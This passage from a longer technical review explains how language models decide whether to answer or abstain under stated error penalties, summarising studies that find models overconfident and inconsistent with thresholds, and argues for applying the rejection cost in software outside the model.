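If c varies from hour to hour and case to case, it would be convenient to tell the model its current value. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for tests of language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points.

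If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. To turn the scores into losses, subtract each from 1, which gives 0 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and 1/(1 − t) for a mistake. Multiplying by 1 − t then gives 0, 1 − t and 1. These are Chow's losses with c = 1 − t, so the confidence target is Chow's rule in another form. For the patient with the cough, whose notes support "no pneumonia" at 70%, the results are:

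| Target t | Penalty for a mistake | Rejection cost c | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.2 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | −2.0 | abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Ordinary benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, which amounts to c = 1, so a model can never gain by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess. They acknowledge that a penalty based on real harm would depend on the application and its users, so their targets are somewhat arbitrary, and a clinic would still have to work out its own c.

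### Do models respond to stated penalties?

The follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt stated a credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a mistake. All four models abstained more as the credit rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

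However, they did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Yet the models abstained about as often at every penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

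The researchers then asked each model for its confidence and applied the correct threshold themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to abstain. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale where abstaining scores 0, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost exactly 0.

But even with the right threshold, no model scored above 0, so none did better than always abstaining. Their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with an average gap of 84 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The models were poorly calibrated and also failed to apply the threshold, and correcting the second fault did not correct the first.

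In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models use some internal sense of confidence. They first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. When they added that option, low confidence strongly predicted abstention.

To test for cause and effect, they recorded the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining and on questions where it barely did. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activity on other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more.

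The models also abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but they did not apply it accurately. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the rule would never have abstained.

### The wording matters more than the number

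A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the stated cost. Moon separated the effect of the stated threshold t from that of the prompt's wording, using twelve versions of four small open models and 500 factual questions. At t = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more.

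Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, increased their rate by at most 3.4 percentage points. Moon also found inconsistent decisions on individual questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. These inconsistencies affected 40% of questions in the worst version.

One possible explanation is that the models had no reliable estimate of how likely their answers were to be right. To test this, Moon gave each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The twelve versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model follows it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But the threshold hardly changed how often these two abstained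 on ordinary questions, so being able to compare two stated numbers was not enough to make them follow the threshold there.

The frontier models in the follow-up by Kalai and colleagues responded more to stated penalties than Moon's small models did, and size may be part of the reason. Size can't fully explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues also tested some recent commercial models and found little response. Wang's questions were much harder, and the prompts differed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave eleven leading models penalties of up to 100 points and told them to maximise the expected reward. Moon counts it among the studies in which stated penalties changed abstention only partly.

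None of these experiments removed an image and then varied the penalty. The penalty clause in the MM-AQA tests of damaged pictures stated no number, and Moon's results suggest it may have worked mostly by explicitly permitting the model to say "I Don't Know". A proper test would ask the same questions with and without their images at several stated penalties. It would check whether each model answers fewer questions as the penalty rises, and whether it declines the ones for which the image mattered.

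### Applying the cost outside the model

Training has so far only partly taught models to follow a threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words", so a clinic could undo the training by asking for shorter reports.

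Separate software can instead decide whether to show the model's answer, as with TAPS. Moon showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and gave two lettered options. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter for "correct". Moon adjusted this probability using questions with known answers, then compared the result with t. The table compares this method with stating the threshold in the prompt, including the "I abstain" line. The gain is the average score minus the score for always abstaining, where a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and a mistake earns 0.

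| Threshold t | Answered, threshold in prompt | Answered, threshold outside | Gain, threshold in prompt | Gain, threshold outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external threshold necessarily makes the system answer less as t rises. It clearly improves the score at t = 0.5, but at 0.75 the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. The adjustment also used labelled answers to the same questions, so the results look somewhat better than they should. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set at t = 0.75, the system did worse than always abstaining.

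A missing scan can disrupt the model's calibration in the same way, so the clinic needs a separate adjustment for each common pattern of missing inputs. The clinic can then change c, the cost of abstaining, within seconds when an outage fills the reviewers' queue, without retraining the model or relying on it to respond to a cost stated in the prompt.
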